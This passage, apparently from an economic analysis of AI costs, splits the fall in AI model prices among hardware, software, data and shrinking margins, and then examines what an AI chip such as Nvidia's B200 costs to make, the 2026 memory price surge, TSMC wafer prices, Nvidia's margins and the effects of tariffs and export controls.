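Korinek and McKelvey's own estimates come closest to an academic price index for AI computing. They calculate that US spending on AI compute grew about 144% a year in 2024 and 2025, while the amount of compute grew about 213%. The average price of a unit of compute therefore fell about 22% a year (2.44 / 3.13 ≈ 0.78). This means compute per dollar grew about 28% a year, well below Epoch AI's 49%.

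The two figures measure different things. Korinek and McKelvey include all the chips in use, so older chips slow the average improvement. They also assume a constant rent for each type of chip, so their measured price falls only when companies move to newer types. H100 contract rents fell during most of that period, which suggests the true decline was faster than 22%.

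## How much of the fall in AI prices comes from hardware

A dollar buys 28% to 49% more AI computation each year, while the cost of reaching a given test score falls five- to tenfold a year. On a logarithmic scale, cheaper hardware therefore accounts for between a tenth and a quarter of the fall, and better methods and shrinking profit margins account for the rest. More detailed estimates are mostly in the same range, but they are imprecise. Hardware's share would be larger if some software gains depend on new chips or larger training runs.

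### Splitting the price of a test score

Gundlach and colleagues tried to separate the causes. They recovered old prices, from April 2024 to November 2025, from archived copies of Artificial Analysis's website. They matched these with Epoch AI's records of how many tokens each model used on each test. For a test of PhD-level science, this gave 138 prices for 93 models. They then fitted an equation to each test:

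log(cost of taking the test) = β₀ + β₁ × logit(score) + β₂ × t

Here t is the date in years. The logit, ln(score ÷ (1 − score)), stretches the scale near 100%, where each extra point is harder to gain. β₂ gives the yearly change in cost among models with the same score, so a β₂ of −1.67 means the cost falls 5.3-fold (e^1.67) a year.

The main results leave out any model that an earlier one had beaten on both price and score, since a buyer who cares about cost would ignore it. With those models excluded, the cost of a given score fell 5.3-fold a year on the science test and 11.7-fold a year on a test of competition mathematics. Both rates are well below the median in Epoch AI's 2025 study, which priced tokens instead of whole tests.

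To remove the effect of competition, Gundlach and colleagues repeated the exercise with open-weight models only, whose prices should stay close to the cost of chip time. On the science test, open-weight prices fell 4.6-fold a year. The difference between 5.3 and 4.6 is a factor of 1.15, which they attribute to shrinking margins on closed models. They then divided 4.6 by a yearly hardware gain of 1.43, which left 3.2 for better methods:

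5.3 ≈ 1.15 (margins) × 1.43 (hardware) × 3.2 (software)

In logarithms, margins account for 9% of the fall, hardware for 21% and software for 70%. The same steps for the mathematics test give:

11.7 ≈ 2.5 (margins) × 1.43 (hardware) × 3.3 (software)

On the mathematics test, margins account for 37% of the fall in prices, hardware for 15% and software for 48%. The software factor is almost the same on both tests, so the method attributes nearly all of the extra fall in mathematics to competition. This would overstate competition's role if the makers of closed models have become more efficient at mathematics than the makers of open ones, because the method would count that as a falling margin.

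Whether prices fall because of competition or technical progress matters for forecasts. Price cuts due to competition stop once prices reach the competitive level, while technical progress could go on for longer, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues wrote in a 2025 draft of the work.

### Which hardware figure to use

The hardware gain of 1.43 comes from Rahman's *Performance per Dollar Improves Around 30% Each Year* (Epoch AI, 2024). Gundlach and colleagues describe the finding as a 30% yearly fall in cost, which would mean 43% more performance per dollar (1 ÷ 0.7). But the 30% in Rahman's title is a rise in performance per dollar, which cuts the cost by only 23%. On that reading, the divisor should be 1.3 rather than 1.43.

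Other divisors are defensible. Epoch AI's newer estimate for 2023 to 2025 is 1.49. Gundlach and colleagues studied a period that coincides with the switch to Blackwell chips, when the performance per dollar of newly bought chips grew about 1.78-fold a year. A company that kept renting the same H100s gained only from lower rents. The midpoint of the range for one-year contracts fell from $2.35 an hour in spring 2024 to $1.70 in October 2025, a gain of about 1.26-fold a year.

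| Yearly hardware gain | Basis | Hardware's share, science | Software factor, science | Hardware's share, mathematics | Software factor, mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.26 | Renting the same H100 | 14% | 3.7 | 9% | 3.7 |
| 1.30 | Rahman's title | 16% | 3.5 | 11% | 3.6 |
| 1.43 | Gundlach and colleagues | 21% | 3.2 | 15% | 3.3 |
| 1.49 | Epoch AI, 2023–2025 | 24% | 3.1 | 16% | 3.1 |
| 1.78 | Chips bought mid-2024 to late 2025 | 34% | 2.6 | 23% | 2.6 |

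The mix-up over 30% therefore changes little, and 1.43 happens to lie between the two Epoch AI estimates. The choice between renting old chips and buying new ones matters more. Most sellers of AI models probably fell between these cases, since they ran both old and new chips.

In 2026, hardware's contribution turned negative for sellers that had to renew leases on the same H100s at higher rents.

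### How uncertain the split is

The statistical uncertainty is larger than anything in the table. On the science test, the 90% interval for the fall in open-weight prices runs from 2.2-fold to 9.6-fold a year. If hardware improves 1.43-fold a year, it would account for 45% of the smaller fall and 16% of the larger one. The interval for the mathematics test runs from 1.9-fold to 11.3-fold. The estimate for a coding test uses 13 prices and includes too few open-weight models to analyze separately. Its interval runs from a 32-fold yearly fall to a rise in price.

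The result also depends on which models are included. When Gundlach and colleagues included all open-weight models on the science test, not just those that were good value, prices fell only 1.2-fold a year. Dividing by 1.43 then gives 0.85, which would mean software had become less efficient. They suggest that many developers were aiming for something other than a cheap science score, such as fast answers or other abilities.

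Hardware's share also depends on how advanced the ability is. Prices fell 31-fold a year among models with the highest science scores and 1.7-fold a year among those with the lowest. A hardware gain of 1.43-fold a year accounts for 10% of the faster fall and 67% of the slower one. For basic abilities that many models have had for years, cheaper chips may already be the main reason prices still fall. This fits Roodman and Bye's finding that the price of a given score falls more slowly over time.

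The 2025 draft compared models of different ages at prices collected within a few months of each other, when sellers were running all of them on current hardware, so it did not have to divide out the effect of hardware. Prices of open-weight models fell three- to fourfold for each year of model age in a regression, and about twelvefold when the researchers tracked only the cheapest model in each band of scores. The lower figures support a software factor of about three.

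Gundlach and colleagues also cite a study of energy efficiency that found a 3.1-fold gain with hardware held fixed. That gain took two years, from 2023 to 2025, so it comes to only about 1.8-fold a year and is weaker support than it first appears.

### Gains that chips and software share

The software factor is the part of the price fall that remains after accounting for peak speed per dollar. It includes fewer operations per answer, but also numbers stored in fewer bits, better scheduling of requests, and any hardware improvement that peak speed per dollar leaves out, such as Blackwell's faster links between chips.

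Epoch AI reported in November 2026 that the world's capacity to run AI agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while its capacity measured in 8-bit operations had grown 2.6-fold. Each unit of rated speed therefore did about 1.8 times as much useful work as a year earlier. If this gain came entirely from better memory, links and system design, hardware's yearly factor would be about 2.6 (1.49 × 1.8), and its share of the fall on the science test would rise from 24% to almost 60%. The share would stay at 24% if the gain came entirely from serving software.

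The true figure is probably between these extremes because new links help only when the software spreads a model over many chips. The calculation also mixes figures from two periods, so it gives only a rough upper limit.

### Training GPT-2 again

A single well-documented case avoids most of these statistical problems. In January 2026 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy trained a model that slightly outscored GPT-2, the language model OpenAI released in 2019, on a combined measure of 22 tests. Training took 3.04 hours on eight H100 GPUs and cost about $73. In *Beating GPT-2 for <<$100*, Karpathy (2026) put the cost of training GPT-2 at $43,000 and credited the 600-fold fall to better hardware, software, algorithms and data, but did not say how much each contributed.

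How much of the fall comes from hardware depends on what OpenAI's money would have bought in 2019. In a passage quoted by Willison (2026), Karpathy describes the original hardware as 32 "TPU v3 chips" at $8 an hour each. But according to Synced's *The Staggering Cost of Training SOTA AI Models* (2019), $8 an hour rented a device containing four chips, and GPT-2 trained on 256 cores for $256 an hour. Each chip has two cores, according to The Register's *Meet TPU 3.0* (2018), so GPT-2 used 128 chips in 32 devices, and each chip cost $2 an hour.

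Google Cloud's *TPU v3* lists a speed of 123 trillion 16-bit operations a second per chip. Nvidia's product page lists 1,979 trillion for the H100, but a datasheet from Nvidia (2024) notes that such figures assume sparsity, a mode that skips part of the arithmetic. Without sparsity, the H100's speed is half that, or about 989 trillion.

| | 2019 | January 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | 128 TPU v3 | 8 H100 | |
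| Hours | 168 | 3.04 | |
| Price per chip-hour | $2 | $3 | 1.5 times higher |
| Peak speed per chip (operations a second) | 123 trillion | 989 trillion | 8 times higher |
| Chip-hours | 21,504 | 24.3 | 884 times lower |
| Operations at peak speed | 9.5 × 10²¹ | 8.7 × 10¹⁹ | 110 times lower |
| Total cost | $43,000 | $73 | 590 times lower |

A chip-hour became more expensive but provided eight times as much peak speed, so hardware made each operation 5.4 times cheaper. Software, including better data, cut peak computing time by a factor of 110. Multiplied together, these two factors give the full 590-fold fall. On a logarithmic scale, hardware accounts for 26% of the fall and software for 74%.

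Over seven years, hardware improved by about 27% a year, close to the rate in Rahman's title, while software efficiency almost doubled each year. Anyone who mistook the $8 rate for a per-chip rate would calculate a 21-fold hardware gain and attribute nearly half of the fall in prices to hardware.

The 2019 cost is an estimate because, as Synced notes, OpenAI did not disclose how long training took. The one-week figure comes from an online discussion reproduced in sharemywin's Hacker News thread *How much would it cost to replicate GPT-2's model?* If training took half a week, the software factor would drop to 55 and hardware's share would rise to 30%. The calculation also uses list prices, and neither cost includes failed experiments.

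Part of the software gain came from keeping the chips busier. The run summary for Karpathy's nanochat gives a total of 4.33 × 10¹⁹ operations, half of what eight H100s could do at peak speed during the run. The share of peak speed that OpenAI's chips reached in 2019 is unknown. If it was 20%, the low end of the range that Epoch AI has reported for AI training, then busier chips account for a factor of 2.5, and the remaining factor of 44 came from needing fewer operations.

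The cost kept falling on the same machine. A leaderboard on GitHub shows the time dropping to 2.91 hours in early February 2026 with 8-bit numbers, to 2.76 hours with larger batches, and to 2.02 hours in March with a better dataset. By mid-March it was down to 1.65 hours, according to RepoPilot, a site that summarises software projects. At $24 an hour for the machine, the cost had fallen to about $40 in six weeks.

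### How fast training becomes more efficient

Studies of many models give much faster rates than the GPT-2 example. For the best-known early estimate, *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues fitted a statistical model to 230 language models, relating each one's prediction error to its size, the amount of training text and its date. They estimated that the computation needed to reach a given error fell by a factor of about three each year, and by a factor of about 22,000 in total between 2012 and 2023.

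Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026) collects later estimates and gives a best guess of a tenfold gain a year, with an 80% chance that the true rate is between twofold and 50-fold. One of the estimates comes from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which puts many tests on a single scale so that researchers can compare models with no tests in common. Its main method gives a sixfold gain a year, and its other methods give tenfold and 20-fold.

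MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* gives an even higher figure. It tracks the least computation that any model has needed to reach each level of ability. A reader replied on the LessWrong version that the result depends mostly on two inefficient models, Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3. Their developers are widely thought to have used enormous amounts of computation to make up for weaker methods. Later models could match them with much less computation, so the rate overstates progress among the most efficient developers.

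Epoch AI stresses that all this evidence is weak. Each estimate uses few models because developers often keep their training compute secret and tests become too easy within a few years. The estimate by Ho and Besiroglu's group also assumes that every laboratory has equally good methods at any given time. The economist Parker Whitfill has argued that this assumption could make the result as much as nine times too high.

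These rates describe training, while token prices reflect the cost of running a finished model. Model size links the two. A larger model needs more operations per token, and developers who balance size against the amount of training text increase size roughly with the square root of training compute. If the compute needed to train a model of given ability falls tenfold, the model's size should fall about 3.2-fold (√10). Epoch AI's best guess for training thus matches the software factor of about 3.2 in science-test prices, although both figures are too uncertain for the match to be strong evidence. A threefold yearly gain in training would cut model size only 1.7-fold.

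Researchers at Tsinghua University proposed a "densing law" in late 2024 that tracks model size directly. They define a model's density as the number of parameters a reference model would need to match its performance, divided by the number it has. The highest density doubled about every three months, growing more than tenfold a year.

This is faster than the square-root rule predicts, partly because developers now train small models on far more text than that balance calls for. They spend more on training so that each answer needs fewer operations and costs less. Some of the saving on each answer therefore comes from extra computation during training.

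### Better data or better algorithms

A tenfold yearly gain would make DeepSeek-V3, released in late 2024, about a million times as efficient to train as GPT-2. Epoch AI finds this hard to explain by algorithms alone, since the two models are not very different in design. It suggests that much of the gain came from better data. Developers once trained on barely filtered web pages, but now they select, rewrite and even generate text to teach models the abilities they want.

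An experiment in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel and his coauthor Han, supports this. It compares two upgrades. One replaces the design and training methods of GPT-2 with those of OLMo-2, a recent open model, and the other replaces a 2019 collection of web pages with a carefully filtered one from 2025. The newer data made more difference, although Patel and Han call it naive to conclude that work on models mattered much less. In Karpathy's project, changing the dataset also gave a larger gain than either of the two steps before it.

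Better training data can hide a hardware cost. In distillation, developers train a small model to imitate the answers of a larger one. Epoch AI cites DistilBERT, a small language model that kept 97% of the larger BERT's ability with 3% of the training compute. This 30-fold saving was possible only because someone had already trained BERT. Most estimates of efficiency include the small model's computation but not the large one's.

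### Gains that appear only at large scale

Some new methods save little compute in small training runs but a great deal in large ones. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues trained small models with new and old methods to test how much this difference matters (*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, 2025).

Researchers took a modern transformer, the design behind today's language models, and replaced its newer components one at a time with older ones. Most of the newer components each saved less than half of the computation. All the tested improvements together, including the move to transformers, gave a 7.9-fold efficiency gain over an LSTM, the design that transformers replaced. Multiplying the separate gains gives 21.7-fold, so estimates made that way overstate progress.

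They then trained both designs at several sizes. A model's error falls towards a floor as training compute C grows:

error above the floor = a × C^(−α)

A design with a larger α makes better use of extra computation. If the old design needs C operations to reach some level of error, the new one needs fewer by this factor:

efficiency gain ∝ C^(1 − α_old/α_new)

The transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew with compute because the transformer had the larger scaling exponent. If the exponents had been equal, the gain would have been the same at every scale. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computation as the transformer to reach a fairly high error, and 29 times as much to reach a lower one.

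Extended to about 1.3 × 10²² operations, a typical training run for a notable model in 2023, the measurements give a total gain of about 3,360-fold since 2012:

- The change from LSTMs to early transformers supplied a factor of 352.
- A better balance between model size and training text supplied a factor of 3.7. Developers had earlier made models too large for the amount of text.
- All the other changes supplied a factor of 2.6.

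The first two depend on scale, and they make up 88% of the gain on a logarithmic scale. For a training run of only 10¹⁶ operations, the total gain from algorithms might be as little as 20-fold. Moore's law, with a doubling every two years, gives a 32-fold gain in a decade. A developer who trained only small models would have gained more from chips than from algorithms.

In an earlier study, Ho and Besiroglu's group gave a very different account of the transformer, crediting it with a sevenfold gain, about a fifth of the total on a logarithmic scale. But they warned that this could be too low if the transformer also made it easier to use more compute, which is the effect the newer experiments found.

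The measured rate of progress also depends on the model used as the baseline. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues consider a series of increasingly large transformers that use a mixture of experts. Their efficiency gain over LSTMs grows by about 63% a year as training runs get bigger, but their gain over ordinary transformers stays at twofold. A developer who already uses transformers therefore can't expect another 63% next year from the same invention.

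Karpathy's result fits the idea that progress is slower at a fixed small scale. He needed 110 times less peak computing time than OpenAI did in 2019, a gain of less than twofold a year, while most estimates for larger models range from threefold to 20-fold a year. But both GPT-2 and his model are transformers, so substantial gains are possible without a new basic design.

The main weakness of the scaling result is how far it extrapolates. The test models had at most 29 million parameters, and the trend has to hold over about five more powers of ten to reach that 2023 scale. A small error in the LSTM's exponent would change the total greatly, although the two scale-dependent changes still account for most of the gain when the gap between the exponents is 25% larger or smaller. The experiments also leave out better data and everything developers have learned since 2023 about training models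 to reason.

### Whether software progress needs more hardware

If many software gains appear only at large scale, developers need ever larger training runs to benefit from them. They also need computing power to find them. Karpathy tuned many settings on small models but warned that the results don't always transfer to larger ones. A method that looks useless in a small test may matter most in a large run, and a developer with few chips would miss it.

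New software can also depend on a particular chip. Karpathy's fast run used FlashAttention-3, a program that speeds up a central step of the transformer but works only on Nvidia's Hopper chips. In the split above, all of this counts as software.

Some progress, however, needs no extra hardware. Karpathy's project cut its training time by 46% in six weeks on the same eight chips. In early 2026, Epoch AI observed that models had improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute. It thinks better data explains this more easily than scale does. Improving data may also depend on scale, but nobody has measured this well.

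Even if all software progress required larger training runs, cheaper chips would explain only part of that progress. Epoch AI estimates that the compute used in frontier training runs grows fivefold a year, while its cost grows 3.5-fold. Measured in logarithms, cheaper computation accounts for about 22% of the growth in compute, and bigger budgets account for the rest. On the science test, software accounts for 70% of the fall in price. Attributing 22% of that software share to chips would raise their total share from 21% to about 37%.

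Slower growth in spending would then reduce software progress more than slower improvement in chips. The 63% yearly gain over LSTMs is based on training compute growing about 4.1-fold a year. If budgets stopped growing, compute would grow only as fast as chips improve, 1.49-fold a year, and the same relation would give a yearly gain of about 15%.

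## What a chip costs to make and who sets its price

An AI chip sells for about five times what it costs to make. Its price therefore depends heavily on the profit margins of a few companies, and those margins can change while the technology stays the same. In 2026 memory makers raised their prices several-fold, and Nvidia told customers that its systems would cost more from early 2027.

### From design to sale

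Nvidia designs its processors but owns no chip factories. It sends each design to TSMC, which prints many copies on a silicon wafer and cuts the wafer into separate processors, called dies. SK hynix, Samsung and Micron make most of the high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of stacked memory chips. TSMC then joins the dies and the memory stacks into one package, a step called advanced packaging. Other manufacturers mount the packages on circuit boards and build the boards into servers and racks.

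Epoch AI estimates that TSMC makes the dies about 16 weeks before a finished chip ships and packages them about 8 weeks before. The memory has to arrive before packaging begins, so a memory shortage holds up dies that are already finished.

### What a B200 costs to make

Epoch AI's *NVIDIA’s B200 costs around $6,400 to produce, with memory accounting for half* breaks down the cost of one Blackwell chip:

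| Part | Cost | Share |
|---|---|---|
| High-bandwidth memory | $2,900 | 45% |
| Advanced packaging | $1,100 | 17% |
| Good parts lost in failed packages | about $1,000 | 16% |
| Two processor dies | $900 | 14% |
| Power parts, circuit board, assembly and testing | about $500 | 8% |

The dies do all the arithmetic but account for less than 15% of the cost. Their cost depends on the price of a wafer and on the yield, which is the share of dies that work:

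cost of a working die = wafer price ÷ (dies per wafer × yield)

Epoch AI estimates that TSMC charges $17,000 for a wafer made with the B200's process. Each die covers about 800 square millimeters, so roughly 64 fit on a wafer. Yields are low because the dies are so large. At a yield of 60%, about 38 of the 64 dies work, and each costs about $440. Epoch AI allows for yields between 40% and 70%, which puts the cost of the B200's two dies between about $760 and $1,330.

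A B200 has 192 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which costs about $15 a gigabyte. The H100 had 80 gigabytes of an older type.

Packaging has a yield too, and failures at this stage are expensive because nobody can recover the dies and memory from a faulty package. Each good chip has to cover the parts lost in the bad ones:

cost of losses = (dies + memory) × (1 ÷ packaging yield − 1)

Each package contains $3,800 of parts, so a yield of 80% adds $950 to the cost of each good chip, and a yield of 95% adds $200. Epoch AI considers yields from 65% to 95% and says Blackwell's yields were low early in production but have improved. Memory makes up about three-quarters of the lost value and, with this waste included, about $3,700 of the $6,400.

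The packaging figure is less direct than the others. TSMC does not publish a price, so Epoch AI estimated TSMC's revenue from this kind of packaging, assigned Nvidia a share of it, and divided that share by the number of Blackwell chips.

### The sale price and the cost of design

A B200 sells for a reported $30,000 to $40,000. At $35,000, the gap between price and production cost is about $28,600, a gross margin of 82%. Not all of this gap is profit, because Epoch AI's estimate of production cost leaves out research, design and software, which Nvidia must pay for no matter how many chips it sells.

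Design costs favor companies that sell many chips. A $2 billion design would add $400 to the cost of each chip if the company sold five million, but $20,000 if it sold 100,000. Epoch AI assumes sales of 4.5 to 5 million Blackwell chips, so Nvidia's design cost per chip would be near the low end of this range.

In the quarter that ended in October 2026, Nvidia reported operating expenses of $9.2 billion, which include research, sales and administration, or 8% of its $115.8 billion revenue. At that rate, these expenses add roughly $2,800 to the cost of a $35,000 chip. Together with the production cost, that makes about $9,200, still little more than a quarter of the price.

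Nvidia sells most Blackwell chips inside servers and racks, and it probably earns a lower margin on the other parts. This is why its company-wide margin, about 75%, is below its margin on the chip alone.

### Why memory and packaging limited output

Memory has become a larger part of the bill for the whole industry. Epoch AI multiplied the component costs of chips from Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon by the number produced each quarter:

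| Component | Early 2024 | Late 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Memory | 52% | 63% |
| Advanced packaging | 19% | 15% |
| Processor dies | 14% | 13% |
| Other parts | 15% | 10% |

Total spending on components rose from about $22 billion in 2024 to $52 billion in 2025, and memory made up some $20 billion of the increase. Memory's share of spending probably rose too, since newer chips carry much more memory, but the estimates are uncertain. If every component's cost were at the extreme least favorable to that conclusion, memory's share could have been as high as 62% at the start and as low as 54% at the end.

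The same four companies used over 90% of the world's advanced packaging and HBM in 2025, but only about 12% of its most advanced processor dies. Epoch AI concludes that packaging and memory were the main limits on production that year. TSMC also makes advanced dies for phones and laptops, so an AI company that needed more could outbid the phone and laptop makers. Packaging and HBM had few other buyers to outbid, and more output required new production lines. TSMC increased its packaging capacity from about 15,000 wafers a month at the end of 2023 to about 70,000 two years later.

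Manufacturers make HBM mainly for AI chips, so AI companies would use most of it even in a glut. The 90% share therefore does not prove a shortage by itself. But the 12% share is good evidence that dies were not the constraint in 2025.

金融界's *再涨价！消息称台积电先进晶圆价格2027Q1拟计划再上调6%~8%* (2026) relays a Korean report that TSMC is running five factories for its 2-nanometer process at full capacity and that some customers can't get more wafers. TSMC now reportedly considers customers' finances and their progress in building data centers when it allocates capacity, according to TechSpot's *Wafer prices may climb up to 20% next year* (2026).

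### The memory price rise of 2026

HBM is a form of DRAM, the working memory in every computer. Global DRAM revenue was nearly $200 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up 369% from a year earlier, according to figures from the research firm Counterpoint in TechRadar's *Memory price skyrockets*. Shipments, measured in bits, rose only about 4%. If both increases are from a year earlier, the average price per bit rose 4.5-fold (4.69 ÷ 1.04). TechRadar doesn't make clear whether the 4% is a quarterly figure, but even if shipments had grown 25% over the year, the price would have risen almost fourfold.

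Prices of individual products rose as steeply. The contract price of a common 16-gigabit memory chip went from $8.70 in October 2025 to $48 in September 2026.

AI companies drove this rise by buying standard DRAM as well as HBM. AI agents run programs, search files and keep records on general-purpose servers, which use standard DRAM. HBM revenue nearly doubled, but revenue from other types of DRAM grew faster, so HBM's share of DRAM revenue fell in the third quarter. Phone and PC makers had to compete for the same supply, and their shipments fell by about 20%.

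Evertiq's *Memory to account for 68% of cloud giant CapEx by 2027* (2026) gives August figures from TrendForce, another market research firm, which tracks what cloud companies pay under contract. The price of server DRAM rose 64% in the second half of 2025, and TrendForce expected it to rise another 270% in 2026. Together these would make a sixfold rise in 18 months. Most of the rise came in the first half of 2026, when prices almost doubled in the first quarter and grew by more than half in the second, before slowing. Over the same periods, the price of server storage drives rose 35% and then an expected 235%.

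The contract price of HBM4, the newest generation of HBM, did not change during 2026, so makers of AI chips avoided much of that year's increase. But TrendForce expects HBM prices to rise by 70% to 140% in 2027. EconoTimes' *TrendForce Sees DRAM Price Growth Slowing After 2026 Fourth Quarter* (2026) gives $3 to $5.50 per gigabit for HBM4 in 2027, or $24 to $44 per gigabyte. Epoch AI's figure for the older HBM in a B200 is $15 per gigabyte.

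### Forecasts and earlier cycles

TrendForce expects prices of general-purpose DRAM to keep rising through 2027, but more slowly. It forecasts increases of 5% to 10% in the first quarter, 3% to 8% in the second and 0% to 5% in each of the last two, which compound to between 8% and 31% over the year. Counterpoint expects prices to stabilize around the middle of 2027.

According to Evertiq's *DRAM revenue jumps 24.5% as cloud giants keep ordering* (2026), the slowdown is happening because long-term contracts now cap the price of nearly half the memory customers buy, and because phone and PC makers can't afford much more. TrendForce also expects shipments to grow as suppliers add capacity.

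*DRAM price gains fall short as supply shrinks up to 50%* (Han, 2026), a report in the trade publication DigiTimes, cites industry sources who expect supply from the leading makers to fall by 30% to 50% for two or three quarters. A fall of that size in total output would be hard to reconcile with TrendForce's forecast. Both could be right if the makers are diverting memory from smaller buyers to cloud companies with long contracts.

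The memory chip market has gone through many booms and busts. Different makers' chips are largely interchangeable, and a new factory takes years to build. When prices are high, all the makers expand, and their new factories tend to open together. In the glut that follows, each maker keeps its factory running as long as sales cover materials and labor, so prices can fall below the full cost of production. Prices peaked in 2018 and fell sharply in 2019. They fell again in 2022 and 2023, when the big makers lost money.

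Server memory peaked at about $1 per gigabit in 2018. DRAM later sold for 20 to 30 cents per gigabit, and in the third quarter of 2026 the average price was $1.90. These figures cover somewhat different products, but the price swings are far larger than the differences between them. The 2026 price is almost twice the 2018 peak and six to nine times the later low. Neither increase is a useful guide to the cost of making memory, which changes much more slowly than its price.

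High profits are already drawing in new supply. TrendForce's *CXMT Gross Margin Hits 87% in Q2 to Rival Memory Giants* (2026) reports that the Chinese memory maker CXMT earned a gross margin of 87% in the second quarter of 2026. CXMT charged shortage prices like other makers, so its entry hasn't yet made memory cheap. EconoTimes reports that Chinese companies should complete most of their planned new memory capacity within two years.

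If this cycle ends like earlier ones, memory prices will fall steeply sometime after 2027. Suppliers expect tight supply into 2028 and beyond, but they made similar predictions in past booms, and they benefit when customers sign long contracts.

### What counts as memory spending

TrendForce's *Memory Prices Soar* (2026) estimates that memory will take 47% of large cloud companies' capital spending in 2026 and 68% in 2027. That spending includes buildings, power equipment and networks, whereas Epoch AI's figure of 63% is memory's share of the components in an AI chip.

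TrendForce's total covers DRAM and NAND flash, the memory used in storage drives. *記憶體合約價飆升 預估明年占主要CSP資本支出比重高達68%* (高, 2026) lists rising HBM prices as one reason for the higher share in 2027, so the total seems to include the memory inside AI chips. But HBM can explain only a small part of the 47%, because the memory in a B200 that sells for $35,000 costs Nvidia about 8% of that price. Most of the total must come from ordinary server memory and storage drives.

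The forecast for 2027 implies, oddly, that cloud companies would spend 9% less on processors, networks, power and buildings combined, in a year when JPMorgan expects shipments of AI chips to rise by 43% and Nvidia plans to charge more for its systems. TrendForce expects total capital spending to grow by 50% that year. For every $100 that cloud companies invest in 2026, they would spend $47 on memory and $53 on everything else. In 2027 they would invest $150, of which $102 would go to memory and $48 to everything else.

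The growth in memory spending is possible. TrendForce expects the supply of server DRAM and HBM to rise 27% in bits, so spending would slightly more than double if average prices rose 70%. Prices could rise that much because most of 2026's increases came too late to affect the whole year, and HBM's increase is still to come. The decline in spending on everything else is doubtful, so either the 68% is too high or total spending will grow by more than 50%.

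Cloud companies can also reduce the amount of memory in each system. Options include smaller memory modules for servers, less HBM on future AI chips, and even chips with a model's design built permanently into the circuits. The first two would make new hardware cheaper but less capable, since memory limits both model size and response speed.

### Wafer prices

In July 2026, Nikkei reported that TSMC was also negotiating price increases of up to 10% from the start of 2027, on old processes as well as new ones. *TSMC, 내년 반도체 생산가격 최대 10% 올린다* (박, 2026) attributes the increase to the cost of materials and equipment and to new factories in the United States, Japan and Germany. TSMC does not comment on its prices, but told the outlet that it sets them for the long term and not by current market conditions.

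Customers who want extra capacity may pay more. *TSMC eyes price hikes of up to 25% on chip production services* (Shilov, 2026) reports a basic increase of 5% to 10% for advanced processes and a further 10% to 15% for additional wafers for high-performance chips, the category that includes AI chips. Later reports gave higher figures. In October, 金融界 relayed a claim that TSMC would add 6% to 8% for its most advanced wafers on top of an increase of 10% to 20%. TechSpot reported that by November, TSMC and other manufacturers were notifying Taiwanese chip designers of increases ranging from 10% to more than 20%.

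These increases have little effect on the price of a large AI chip. If the $17,000 wafer became 20% more expensive, the two dies in a B200 would cost $180 more and losses in packaging would add about $50, which together is less than 1% of the sale price. If the price of HBM doubled, the production cost would rise by about $3,700, or more than 10% of the sale price. The rising cost of a transistor is therefore a problem mainly for makers of cheaper chips. Taiwanese chip designers told the press that their gross margins could fall by four to five percentage points if they can't pass the increase on.

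### Nvidia's margins and its prices for 2027

Nvidia's gross margin was 74.8% in the quarter to October 2026, against 75.0% the quarter before and 73.4% a year earlier. It expects 71% to 72% next quarter, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026). On its August earnings call, Nvidia blamed the coming decline on rising DRAM and HBM prices, according to 钛媒体's *英伟达：伴随产品涨价落地与新一代高毛利产品放量，2028财年毛利率将修复至72%-73%*.

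Nvidia is also passing the cost on. In August it told customers that many systems shipping early in 2027, including those with the current Grace Blackwell chips and the new Vera Rubin ones, would cost over 15% more, according to Fortune's *Nvidia customers notified about AI-related price hikes above 15%* (2026). *Nvidia says it’s raising some prices more than 15%* (Morganbesser, 2026) also links the increase to memory. Huang expects a margin of 72% to 73% in the following financial year and said the company had decided to "rip the band-aid off", according to *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang 'rips the Band-Aid off'* (Moriarty, 2026).

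A rough calculation from the B200 estimate suggests that memory could explain an increase of this size. If the B200's 192 gigabytes of memory cost $24 to $44 per gigabyte, TrendForce's range for HBM4, the chip would cost about $8,600 to $13,400 to make instead of $6,400. Nvidia could cover the difference by charging 6% to 20% more for a $35,000 chip, a range that includes 15%. Complete systems also contain ordinary memory and storage, which have become more expensive.

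Even so, Nvidia may gain from the increase. A system that sells for $100 at a 75% margin costs $25 to make. If the price rises to $115 and the margin falls to 72.5%, the cost must have risen to about $31.60, but Nvidia's gross profit would still grow from $75 to about $83.40. The customer would pay for the whole increase in cost and some additional profit. This assumes that the 15% increase applies to everything Nvidia sells, which it may not.

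A buyer who pays 15% more for the same machine gets 13% less performance per dollar. At the recent growth rate of 49% a year, chips make up that loss in about four months, so a price increase can delay the long-run improvement without ending it.

Memory makers now have higher gross margins than Nvidia. Micron's reached 84.9% in its third fiscal quarter of 2026, according to Insider Monkey's *Micron’s Gross Margin Just Beat Nvidia’s. Nvidia’s Memory Problem Explains Why*. In 2025, an AI chip was expensive mainly because Nvidia could charge far more than it paid for the parts. By late 2026, memory makers could also charge far more for memory than it cost them to produce.

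### Export controls and tariffs

US export controls restrict which AI chips Nvidia can sell in China. In its revenue forecast for the quarter ending in January 2027, Nvidia assumes it will sell no data-center computing products there. Losing a large group of buyers would normally lower prices elsewhere, but other customers have more than replaced them. Nvidia still expects revenue of about $130 billion, 12% more than in the previous quarter, although an extra week accounts for part of the increase.

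Looser export controls could raise prices outside China, because Chinese companies would bid for the same chips and Nvidia could not quickly make more without more memory and packaging. Within China, the controls protect local chipmakers from their strongest competitor, so those makers can charge more for a chip of a given speed.

The effect of a tariff depends on what it covers. A 10% tariff on a finished B200 imported at $35,000 would add $3,500, more than the cost of the chip's memory. The same rate on its two bare dies would add $90. Most of the tariff on the finished chip is charged on Nvidia's margin, which makes up most of the price. Nvidia could absorb the tariff, but it has little reason to while customers are competing for supply.

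Tariffs and export controls change the level of chip prices, but they don't change how fast chips improve from year to year unless they last long enough to affect research or factory construction.

### What competition could do to prices

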